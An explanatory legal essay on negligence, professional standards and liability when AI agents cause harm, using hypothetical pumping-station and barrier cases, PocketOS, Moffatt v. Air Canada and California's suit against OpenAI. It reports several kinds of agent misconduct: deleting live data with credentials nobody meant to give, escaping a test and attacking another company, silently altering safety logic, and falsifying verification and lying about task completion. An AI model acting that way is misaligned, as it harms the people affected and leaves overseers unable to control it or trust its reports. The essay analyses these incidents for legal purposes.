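A developer's professional status would affect several parts of a negligence case. The comparison below simplifies how Kaner and Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, describe American law, which varies by state.

| | Ordinary care | Customary care |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury decides | Whether a reasonable person with the defendant's skills would have acted this way | Whether the defendant followed a practice the profession accepts |
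| Effect of following custom | Evidence of care, which the jury may reject | Normally a complete defence |
| Expert evidence of custom | Often useful | Normally required |
| A client's purely financial loss | Usually not recoverable | Often recoverable |
| Contract terms limiting liability | Often valid | Usually invalid |

The customer of a failed software project would therefore often benefit if the law treated developers as professionals. The injured cyclist might be worse off, because the jury could no longer reject the industry's customary practices. This may explain why lawyers disagree about which standard is stricter. The Eighth Circuit thought a breach of the professional standard was harder to prove, while Kaner thought it was easier. Choi argues that a profession may demand more care than a jury would on some points and less on others, so neither standard is stricter in general.

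The best-known case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American east coast. They had no working radio receivers and so missed weather reports that would have led careful captains to take shelter. Some tugs carried radios, but this was not the general custom. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

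Suppose it becomes normal for developers to approve an agent's work after reading its summary and seeing that the tests pass. The developer of the barrier software does this, and the cyclist's lawyer discovers that nobody tested the new version with an obstacle under the barrier. The developer calls experts who testify that nine in ten developers would have done the same. That evidence could end the case if the standard is customary care, but under ordinary care the jury can accept it and still find the developer negligent.

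A common practice does not automatically set the standard of care, because competent practitioners may not accept it, as with speeding. Experts might accept a quick look at a change to a website's colours but not at a change to a moving barrier. Choi also notes that customary care still allows liability for obviously unacceptable practices.

Hand's reasoning is most persuasive where the neglected precaution would have taken little money or effort. A radio was a small expense next to a barge full of coal. Testing the barrier with an obstacle would take a few minutes, and a narrower token would have taken PocketOS almost no effort. Reading every line an agent writes takes much longer, and may use up most of the time the agent saved. A developer could reasonably argue that the industry had considered and rejected that precaution as not worth the effort, whereas the tug owners had simply been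 slow to adopt radios.

The reply is that a new custom deserves less respect than an old one. Courts value custom because it can reflect years of experience with accidents. Developers who recently started skimming agents' work may have done so because there is so much of it, not because they have learned that skimming is safe.

According to *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a 2016 American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, presumably because they will overrule bad ones. If doctors usually approve the recommendations without much thought, the exemption loses its justification.

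### Codes and standards as evidence

Lawyers can introduce the ACM Code or a technical standard in a negligence trial, but courts normally treat it as evidence of what reasonable care required, not as the rule itself. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported American cases and found that complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and that failing to comply rarely did so by itself. Their sample was fairly small, and they disclose using ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but the finding fits section 13 of the Restatement and *The T.J. Hooper*.

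In the surveyed cases, the weight of a standard as evidence depended on what a party was using it to prove, whether it applied to that defendant and that risk, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert presented it. Most of the material on supervising agents would be open to challenge on at least one of these points. The rules in DO-178C are detailed, but they were written for aviation software, not booking software. ACM published its brief on agentic AI in June 2026, two months after the deletion at PocketOS, so the brief would be poor evidence of what the company should have known in April.

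*Diversified Graphics* shows how a code can help a claimant. The manufacturer's expert witness had mostly given his personal opinions, and the appeal court agreed that he could have stated the professional standard more clearly. But Ernst & Whinney's own guidelines included the accounting profession's standards for advisory work, which required such work to be "adequately planned, supervised, and controlled". The guidelines and the testimony together were enough for the jury to find a breach.

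The same could happen to a software company that writes the ACM Code's principles into its own rules. If its policy requires someone to review an agent's credentials after every model change, and nobody does, the claimant's lawyer will probably read the policy aloud to the jury. Some companies may respond by writing vaguer policies, which are less likely to prevent accidents.

Defendants also use standards. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the judge allowed Tesla, over the claimants' objection, to cite a standard that sorts driving systems into levels. Tesla wanted to show that its system was the kind that a driver must supervise full-time. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. A company that sells coding agents could similarly cite standards that tell users to review the output, but a jury might not find this sufficient.

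Breaking a safety statute can by itself establish breach of duty if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. Breaking the ACM or IEEE code does not have this effect, because the codes are not statutes. Obeying a safety statute is usually only the minimum required, and Hurwitz and Lu warn AI companies not to expect compliance with official standards to protect them from lawsuits unless the legislature says so.

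### Choi's case for treating developers as professionals

Choi argues that courts have been using the wrong test. The traits listed in the *Staten Island Hospital* case come from early twentieth-century sociologists, who were trying to describe what distinguished "gentlemanly" occupations from others. When courts first developed malpractice law, medicine and law had little prestige and no settled system of education, so those traits cannot explain why courts defer to these professions.

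He proposes three conditions instead: practitioners must use judgement because the science of their field is uncertain, even competent practitioners therefore cannot avoid bad outcomes, and society needs the service despite those outcomes. Surgeons meet all three, since some patients will die even when the surgeon is careful, and a jury that sees only the death may blame the surgeon unfairly. Electricians do not meet all three, because they largely agree on how to prevent fires.

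Choi thinks software developers resemble surgeons in this respect. Any complex program contains undetected errors, experts disagree about the best way to write one, and an error that looks obvious after an accident may have been very hard to find beforehand. Under a customary care standard, developers could follow any respectable school of thought but would still be liable for incompetence. The standard would also give codes of ethics more legal force, because a code that reflects real practice helps define a profession's custom. Choi therefore thinks ACM has the order backwards when it hopes a better code will bring legal recognition.

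That last point depends on the code reflecting what developers do. An experiment by McNamara and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since reading the ACM Code made no detectable difference to developers' choices. If the code requires extraordinary care but most developers skim, a court applying customary care might well accept skimming as sufficient.

The more general worry is self-governance, since Choi acknowledges that members of a profession may protect one another by keeping silent about bad practice. He replies that experts would at least have to describe the industry's customs in open court. Choi also cites the legal scholar Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually ceasing to defer to custom even in medicine. If Peters is right, doctors are losing the protection that developers would be asking for.

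Sharma (2025) objects that changing the standard of care would achieve little without professional institutions and a change of culture, and wants AI engineering to become a full profession. Kaner, however, thought that programmers who wanted professional status should first understand the additional liability it would bring.

Choi is less confident about the people who build AI models. In *AI Malpractice*, he argues that their work is more uniform than ordinary programming and easier to measure, so they may eventually agree on standards that a jury could apply as reasonable care. He also thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI. For the time being he favoured strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove carelessness. He compared AI to aviation in the 1930s, which American law classed as an ultrahazardous activity. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal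 scholarship, agrees with him on this. But in his other article of the same year, Choi wrote that fault should be the starting point for AI liability and that customary care was arguably a better fit than reasonable care. He seems to think the choice depends on how ready AI is for public use, and his premise that society can do without it becomes harder to defend as more businesses rely on it.

Choi did not write his theory for developers who delegate work to an agent, but his three conditions can be applied to them. Competent people disagree about how much of an agent's code to read and which tasks to give it, so there is a fair argument for deferring to professional judgement on those questions. But developers generally agree that a backup should be stored separately from the original, so on Choi's own reasoning a jury should be free to find that a developer who failed to do this was careless.

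## Who answers for what an AI agent does

Negligence law judges the conduct of people and companies, so anyone harmed by an AI agent still has to find a person or company to sue. Lawyers usually start by comparing the agent to a tool, an employee or an independent contractor. If it is a tool, its user is responsible for using it carelessly. If it is like an employee, the employer is responsible even if the employer wasn't careless. If it is like an independent contractor, the hirer is generally responsible only for choosing or supervising it badly.

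### An agent shuts down a pumping station

Suppose a small engineering firm maintains the software that controls a water company's sewage pumping station. One of the firm's engineers asks an AI agent to cut the station's electricity use. The agent rewrites the pump schedule. It also makes the software stop the pumps when a sensor reading is implausible, instead of keeping them running and raising an alarm as before. The engineer puts the new version into service that afternoon. Overnight a sensor clogs, the pumps stop, and sewage floods 20 houses, causing $400,000 of damage.

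The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats software as a tool. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires two people to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Software can't agree to anything, and under a comment on section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. If a program malfunctions, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if nobody expected the malfunction.

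On this view, the householders have to show that the engineer was careless, perhaps because she never ran the new version on a simulator. If they succeed, the firm has to pay, because employers are responsible for their human employees' careless work. If she took every reasonable precaution, the householders get nothing from the firm and would have to argue instead that the agent was a defective product.

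If the agent counted as an employee, the firm would be responsible for the agent's mistakes as well as the engineer's. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The usual reasons are that the employer profits from the work, controls how people do it and can insure against accidents. All three apply reasonably well to a firm that uses an AI agent.

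Vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. A court would have to ask whether a human technician who made the same change as the agent would have been careless, and for a sewage station the answer is probably yes. The firm would then pay damages even if the engineer had supervised the agent faultlessly. The engineer would not, because a supervisor is not the employer and is liable only for her own carelessness.

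Vicarious liability also has a limit that is awkward to apply to software. An employer is not liable for an employee's independent conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. Courts look at what the employee intended, and it is unclear what they would look at for an AI agent.

People who hire independent contractors are not usually responsible for the contractor's carelessness, because contractors choose their own methods and can be sued themselves. There are two main exceptions. The first, in section 7.05 of the Restatement, makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. That section also covers employees, but it matters more with contractors because the hirer is not vicariously liable for them. The second is for non-delegable duties, which the law does not let anyone pass on. Many come from statutes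 or attach to unusually dangerous work. A licensed engineer's responsibility for a sealed design, as in the Hyatt Regency case, is similar.

In the pumping station case, a court that compared the agent to a contractor would ask whether the firm had good reason to trust this agent with safety logic, whether it had kept using the agent after earlier mistakes, and whether anyone had reviewed the agent's work.

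| If the agent is like | Engineer released the change untested | Engineer took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The firm pays | The firm does not pay, but the agent's developer might if the agent was defective |
| An employee | The firm pays | The firm pays if a technician who made the same change would have been careless |
| An independent contractor | The firm pays | The firm pays only if its duty was non-delegable |

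If the practitioner supervised the agent poorly, the firm pays under any of the comparisons, so the choice among them matters only when the agent caused harm despite good supervision.

Comparing an AI agent to a tool is closest to American law as the Restatement describes it. Section 7.05 does not strictly apply to an AI agent, because software is not a legal agent. But its questions about selection and supervision are still useful in an ordinary negligence case, since choosing an unsuitable tool or leaving it unattended can be careless.

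The contractor comparison has a serious weakness. The law excuses the hirer from liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money or insurance, so excusing the hirer may leave the victim with nobody to sue except the developer. Treating the agent as an employee would solve this problem, but it would treat similar firms differently in a way that is hard to justify. A firm would have to pay if its agent failed despite careful testing, but would not be liable in negligence if an equally well-tested conventional control program failed.

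### Four proposals from legal scholars

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions of the human kind, so people might escape liability by having software act for them. They propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI. Under these standards, a firm could not lower its legal duties by replacing a technician with an AI agent.

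This would change more in areas such as defamation, where a defendant's state of mind often matters, than in negligence, which already uses an objective standard. It also leaves open what a court should compare the agent with. An agent might write better control software than most technicians yet occasionally make a mistake that no technician would. Its overall record would suggest using it was reasonable, while the change that flooded the houses would look plainly careless. Ayres and Balkin's approach allows for both negligence and strict liability, which lead to opposite results when the engineer was careful.

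Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law needs only targeted changes. He analyses liability in economic terms and finds that AI mostly resembles traditional products. He argues that courts already handle similar uncertainty about causation in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. This is his reply to scholars who worry that unpredictable software makes causation impossible to prove. He would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law generally does not require proof of carelessness.

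Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from those who have no say, such as a patient whose hospital uses it without telling them. The water company might have known that its engineers used agents and could have objected. The householders had no such choice, which is a good reason to protect them more.

The comparison with medicine works less well when nobody can find out which decision caused the harm. A hospital's records usually show which doctor prescribed what. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes an agent that divides its task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct what happened. Herbosch also limited his analysis to existing and foreseeable "weak" AI, which he described as performing specific, targeted tasks. That description fits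 today's agents rather loosely, because they can work through many steps of a long software project.

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying which websites it may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. Human agents have a duty to keep the principal informed, stay within their authority and be loyal. But Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on software that acts very quickly, on a large scale, and makes decisions nobody can interpret. New technical and legal infrastructure would therefore be needed.

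This account explains well how delegation fails, but it is less helpful for deciding who pays. A human agent's duties are enforceable because the principal can withhold pay or sue. Kolt accepts that these methods have limits with software and so calls for new ones, but a court hearing the householders' case next year would have to decide it without them.

Weinstock is also working on the fourth proposal with his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. They would sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They call this the "canine agentic framework" because it draws on how medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves.

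- **Pomeranians** are low-risk systems with a clear owner, such as a New York City chatbot that wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips. The owner has to fix mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.
- **Pit bulls** are high-risk systems with a clear owner, such as one that helps an emergency room decide which patients to treat first. They need closer regulation.
- **Foxes** are low-risk systems with no single owner, such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified. The law would mostly tolerate them.
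- **Wolves** are high-risk systems that nobody meaningfully oversees or is identifiably responsible for.

The scheme is easy to understand, but it sorts systems, and the risk often depends on how someone has set them up. The agent at PocketOS seemed low-risk, a Pomeranian in the scheme's terms, while it worked on a test system, but it became far more dangerous when it found a token for the live one. The engineering firm's agent would be low-risk on a simulator but high-risk if it had access to the pumps.

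The proposal's "wolves", agents without an owner, are also hard to find in practice. Farrar's example is an incident in July 2026, when agents known to be OpenAI's got out of a test and attacked another company's systems. California has sued OpenAI over them. If its allegations are right, the agents seem to have been what the proposal calls "pit bulls", with a careless owner.

### Blaming the AI

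Defendants have sometimes tried to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

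Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, not an action, but the argument the tribunal rejected would be just as weak for an AI agent.

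A German regional court, LG München I (2026), went further in a ruling dated 28 May. Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. The rule it applied did not require Google to be at fault. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) described the case as an ordinary falsehood with an unusual theory of liability.

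Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a statement does not normally relieve the person who made it of liability, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to verify every one. A company would face a similar difficulty if it sold a coding agent as a way to save time and then blamed the customer for not reading all of the agent's output.

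The court also worried that the publishers would have no remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages did not contain the false claims. The Missouri court had a similar worry about unlicensed fabricators in the Hyatt Regency case.

The Munich ruling is a limited guide to agents because it is an interim injunction, not an award of damages, and concerns reputation. The court also thought that Google's duty to check a summary might begin only after a complaint. The publishers had complained, but the householders had no chance to do so before the pumps stopped. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the decision was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

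The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued that such liability could make many uses of agents commercially unviable, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). An economist might reply that a company probably should not use an agent if it can profit only when other people bear the cost of the agent's accidents. That reply is weaker where other people also receive much of the benefit, which Herbosch thinks the law should take into account.

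Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, treated AI agents as tools in his September 2026 remarks. In April, he had told Congress that the commission would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). His view of agents as tools fits the Restatement and gives the user no excuse. But it does not bind a court in a negligence case, and calling the agent a tool does not settle whether someone used it carelessly.

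### California's ban on the defence

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved Assembly Bill No. 316, which added the section, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's supporters included the state's federation of labour unions, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

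The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Defendants can still use other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. The statute does not make anyone liable without fault, so the householders would still have to prove that the engineering firm was careless.

Even before the statute, claiming that an agent acted autonomously did not rebut an allegation that an engineer had skipped a test. But it might have helped a defendant argue that the agent's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. Under section 1714.46, the firm cannot tell a jury that the agent flooded the houses by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the agent to change the sensor logic. Lawyers will probably dispute the boundary between these two arguments,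 because both rely on much of the same evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident and other occasions when its agents got out of control. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of trouble and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

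An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This could help OpenAI if it shows that the company was about as careful as its competitors. But it could also help California, because OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a danger every major lab has identified was unforeseeable.

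California does not allege negligence, so it does not need to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties to the state, but California is not suing to recover the attacked company's losses. Still, the allegations of poor containment, inadequate monitoring and missed warnings resemble those in a negligent supervision case. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how closely a developer should have watched its agents during testing. That decision would give only indirect guidance to an engineer who uses a finished product.

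Section 1714.46 might not apply to this case. It covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California. OpenAI could argue that the legislature had individual victims in mind, though harm to the public is the basis of a public nuisance claim.

None of these cases has decided how closely a practitioner must supervise an AI agent. *Moffatt* and the Munich ruling make companies responsible for what their AI tells the public, and the claims against OpenAI are still unproven.

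### Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and practitioner

The agent's developer can change the model, test it and warn customers about known faults. The deployer decides what the agent can access, keeps the backups and writes the rules for using it. The practitioner chooses the task, gives the instructions and reviews the result. Google both developed the AI summaries and offered them to the public, so the Munich court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

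Suppose a jury finds the engineering firm 60 percent responsible for the flooded houses because nobody tested the new version. It assigns 25 percent to the agent's developer, which knew the agent tended to alter safety logic and had not warned anyone, and 15 percent to the water company, which had no separate high-water alarm. If the damages are $400,000, the shares are $240,000, $100,000 and $60,000. In some American states each defendant pays only its own share. In others the householders can collect the full amount from one defendant, which then has to recover the other two shares from the other defendants.

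Contracts can change who finally bears the loss. Software companies commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year, and tell customers to check the output before relying on it. If the firm paid the developer $2,400 that year, a valid limit that covers this kind of claim would let it recover only $2,400 of the developer's $100,000 share. After paying the householders in full and recovering $60,000 from the water company, the firm would have lost $337,600. The householders never agreed to the limit, so they could still sue the developer directly.

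The engineering firm can protect itself in the same way. Its contract with the water company might limit what it owes for lost revenue or emergency tankers. A water company with good lawyers might instead insist on higher limits, insurance that covers work done by AI agents, or approval of every change to safety logic. A small firm will often have little power to negotiate with the agent's developer and not much more with a large client, so it may bear a larger share of the risk than of the fault.

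The engineer is also legally responsible for her own carelessness, but claimants usually pursue the employer, which has more money and insurance. A self-employed engineer has no employer to share the cost of a claim.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes more of this liability strict. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems, even if customers only use them online. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

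If the pumping station were in Germany, the engineering firm could be liable as the manufacturer of the control software it supplied, even though an agent had written part of it. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. Careful supervision would make a dangerous fault less likely, but it would not be a defence if the finished software was defective. Where national law allows it, the firm could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult if an ordinary test with a blocked sensor would have revealed it.

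The householders might find it harder to sue the agent's developer. The agent was a tool for making the software, not a component of it, so they would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that this caused the flood. An occasional bad suggestion may not make it defective, particularly if the developer sold the agent for use by engineers who would test its work. If the householders did have a valid claim, the developer could not use a contract term to exclude it.

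Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The householders could claim for their carpets and lost family photographs, but the water company could not claim for the cost of tankers, nor could a car rental business claim for lost bookings. Both businesses would have to rely on their contracts and on national law, and in a negligence case they would again have to show what the engineer should have done differently.

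## What counts as carelessness when an agent's error is hard to foresee

To prove that an engineer was careless, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable engineer would have foreseen the danger. This is fairly easy when someone leaves a ladder across a dark corridor, but harder when an AI agent does something its user never requested and its developer cannot fully explain.

### Selbst's case that negligence law may fail

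Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argued that the spread of AI could leave many injured people without compensation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Negligence law makes people pay only for harm that they could have prevented by taking reasonable care.
2. People who use a tool can prevent its errors from doing harm only by recognising them in time or by not using the tool.
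3. Much AI is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot see, so its users often cannot recognise its errors in time.
4. Using such a tool can still be reasonable, because it may cause fewer injuries than a person working without it.
5. If using the tool was reasonable and nobody could have recognised the error, the user was not careless, and the injured person cannot recover from the user.

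Suppose an AI system tells a doctor that a patient has a rare disease the doctor had not suspected. The doctor has no good basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis, because the point of the system is to notice what doctors miss. If the diagnosis is wrong and the patient dies, a court could still order the doctor to pay, but Selbst points out that this would be strict liability, which he thinks courts are unlikely to want. Without it, AI could reduce the number of injuries but leave the people who are still injured without compensation.

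Selbst was writing about tools that advise a human user, not agents that act by themselves. His third premise is weaker for most agents because they largely do work that people also do. For example, an engineer who sees a command to delete a live storage volume knows what it will do. Selbst makes a similar exception for driverless cars, since anyone watching can tell when a car has hit something.

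However, he relied on the human user to catch absurd mistakes. He describes a drone being trained to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, its trainers switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned to leave the circle on purpose. A person flying the drone with a joystick would have ignored advice to do that, but when an agent runs overnight, no one is there to catch such a mistake.

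Someone could usually have recognised an agent's error, but nobody was looking. Leaving an agent unwatched is a decision, and a court can ask whether that decision was careful.

Some work does fit the third premise. An agent might derive a pump schedule from ten years of rainfall and tide records, using patterns no engineer would have spotted. The engineer tests the schedule on several storms and with a blocked sensor, and it works. Two years later, an unusual combination of tide and rain floods 20 houses. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the householders probably can't show that the engineer was careless.

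Selbst accepts that negligence law might adapt. When hospitals at Duke University introduced an AI system for detecting sepsis, the staff gradually developed new intuitions about it. Once people know that a system tends to get certain cases wrong, failing to guard against those cases becomes careless. But he doubts that the law will adapt quickly, because companies keep their systems' failures secret, a system may fail differently in each place that uses it, and the technology may change before courts have learned much about it.

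### Abungu's reply

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, rejects the idea that AI is unpredictable by nature, drawing on later work by Selbst and two colleagues about abstraction, which means deciding what a design will deal with and what it will leave out. An engineer designing a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers leave out explanation and predictability in much the same way. They choose huge neural networks over simpler models that people can follow, and they train models by rewarding good results instead of specifying each decision. Because developers make these choices to improve performance, Abungu holds, they should not escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted the outcome.

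Opacity is sometimes optional. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths that its builders had made easy to interpret, so they could see that it rated asthma patients as low-risk, probably because such patients seek help early and hospitals treat them urgently. With an opaque model, doctors might never have noticed this.

But the simpler models that Abungu mentions, such as decision trees and sets of rules, cannot do a coding agent's job, so a developer who wants to sell such an agent currently has no transparent design to choose instead. The argument is more persuasive about autonomy, because a developer can decide how much an agent may do before it has to ask for permission. It also extends to deployers and practitioners, who choose what the agent can access and whether anyone monitors it, even though they did not choose the neural network.

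Abungu proposes a three-part framework for American courts. It covers claims against developers for personal injuries caused by agents that carry out many steps with little or no human oversight.

1. Courts should keep the existing rules on foreseeability where these already favour claimants.
2. When deciding whether the developer owed a duty, courts should treat any personal injury from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable.
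3. Juries should continue to examine the particular facts when they decide whether there was a breach and whether the harm was too remote from it.

The second part would change the law most in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts before recognising a duty. Abungu imagines an agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, who then dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure, and a judge might dismiss the case before it reached a jury. Under the proposal, the case would go ahead. Nothing would change in Oregon, where courts at this stage in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable.

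The proposal does not solve Selbst's problem, which is mostly about breach. The patient's family would get their case to a jury but would still have to show what a careful developer would have done differently. The proposal also would not help the people whose houses flooded, because they lost property and their claim is mainly against an engineering firm that used the agent.

### The kind of harm and the path to it

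To decide whether harm was foreseeable, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell later, while people were removing the taxi, and killed a bystander. The court held that the death was foreseeable, though few drivers could have predicted that sequence.

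The same approach applies to breach. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages differ enormously, but the drivers were equally careless because they took the same risk.

At PocketOS, a claimant could argue that the loss of live data was foreseeable because the token had permission to delete it. It would matter little that nobody could have predicted the agent's search through an unrelated file. Similarly, it is enough that the engineer who changed the pumping station's software could have foreseen that an untested change to control software could stop the pumps, even if the engineer could not have foreseen that the agent would alter the response to an implausible sensor reading.

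Lawyers will still argue about how to describe the harm. The claimant will prefer a general description, such as "faulty software stopped the pumps", and the defendant a detailed one, in which an agent meant to save electricity silently rewrote a safety response. Courts have no formula for choosing between them, and some claims fail because the injury was of an unexpected type or the chain of events was too strange.

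Selbst illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so odd that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. Flipping the board over would have been unpredictable in a different sense. In 2020 he thought that AI systems built for a single purpose would stay within their task. Today's agents have many purposes, and OpenAI's agents came closer to flipping the board when they got out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company. Selbst anticipated that if people know a system might do almost anything, more of what it does becomes foreseeable.

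### Errors that practitioners should now expect

Several kinds of error are now familiar enough that a practitioner could hardly call them unforeseeable. Agents delete data that nobody asked them to touch, as at PocketOS and in the loss of 48,000 files that followed in September. They use credentials that nobody meant to give them. They also mistake live systems for test ones, as happened at PocketOS by the agent's own account, and as Railway's engineer had seen elsewhere.

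AI companies have told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about further kinds of error. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes METR's May 2026 report, in which companies described models "falsifying verification", "lying to users about task completion" and taking "reckless excessive measures" to finish a difficult task. A practitioner who relies on an agent's claim that the tests passed therefore takes a risk that the industry has publicly described.

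These disclosures also weaken Selbst's point about secrecy, as do new laws in California and New York that require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. His point about speed has held up better, because each new model may fail in ways the last one did not.

A court asks what the defendant knew or should have known when the accident happened. In April 2026, PocketOS could not have read METR's report, but it did not need to know about AI to foresee its main risk. Engineers have long known that a mistaken command can destroy data if its credentials allow it, and that a backup stored beside the original may be lost with it.

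A kind of error can also be defined too broadly to be useful. Everyone knows that agents make mistakes, so in one sense every mistake is foreseeable, but a practitioner can't work out from that which precautions to take. To prove carelessness, a claimant needs to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken, usually one that was worth the money and effort it required.

### The Hand formula

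The classic test of whether a precaution was worth the burden of taking it comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge and its cargo. Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible.

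Hand expressed his reasoning as a formula. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss, the defendant is careless to omit the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution only makes the accident less likely or less serious, *B* has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Each precaution should also be judged by what it adds to those already in place.

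Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer records, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost a total of $1 million across everyone affected. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000 a year. The company considers three precautions in turn.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
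| Restricted credentials and separate backups | $5,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | $800 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Reading every change the agent makes | $150,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | No |

Together, the three precautions would cost $155,800 and save $19,500. A company that considered them only as a package might wrongly conclude that supervising the agent was not worth the money, even though the first two would cost $5,800 and save $19,000.

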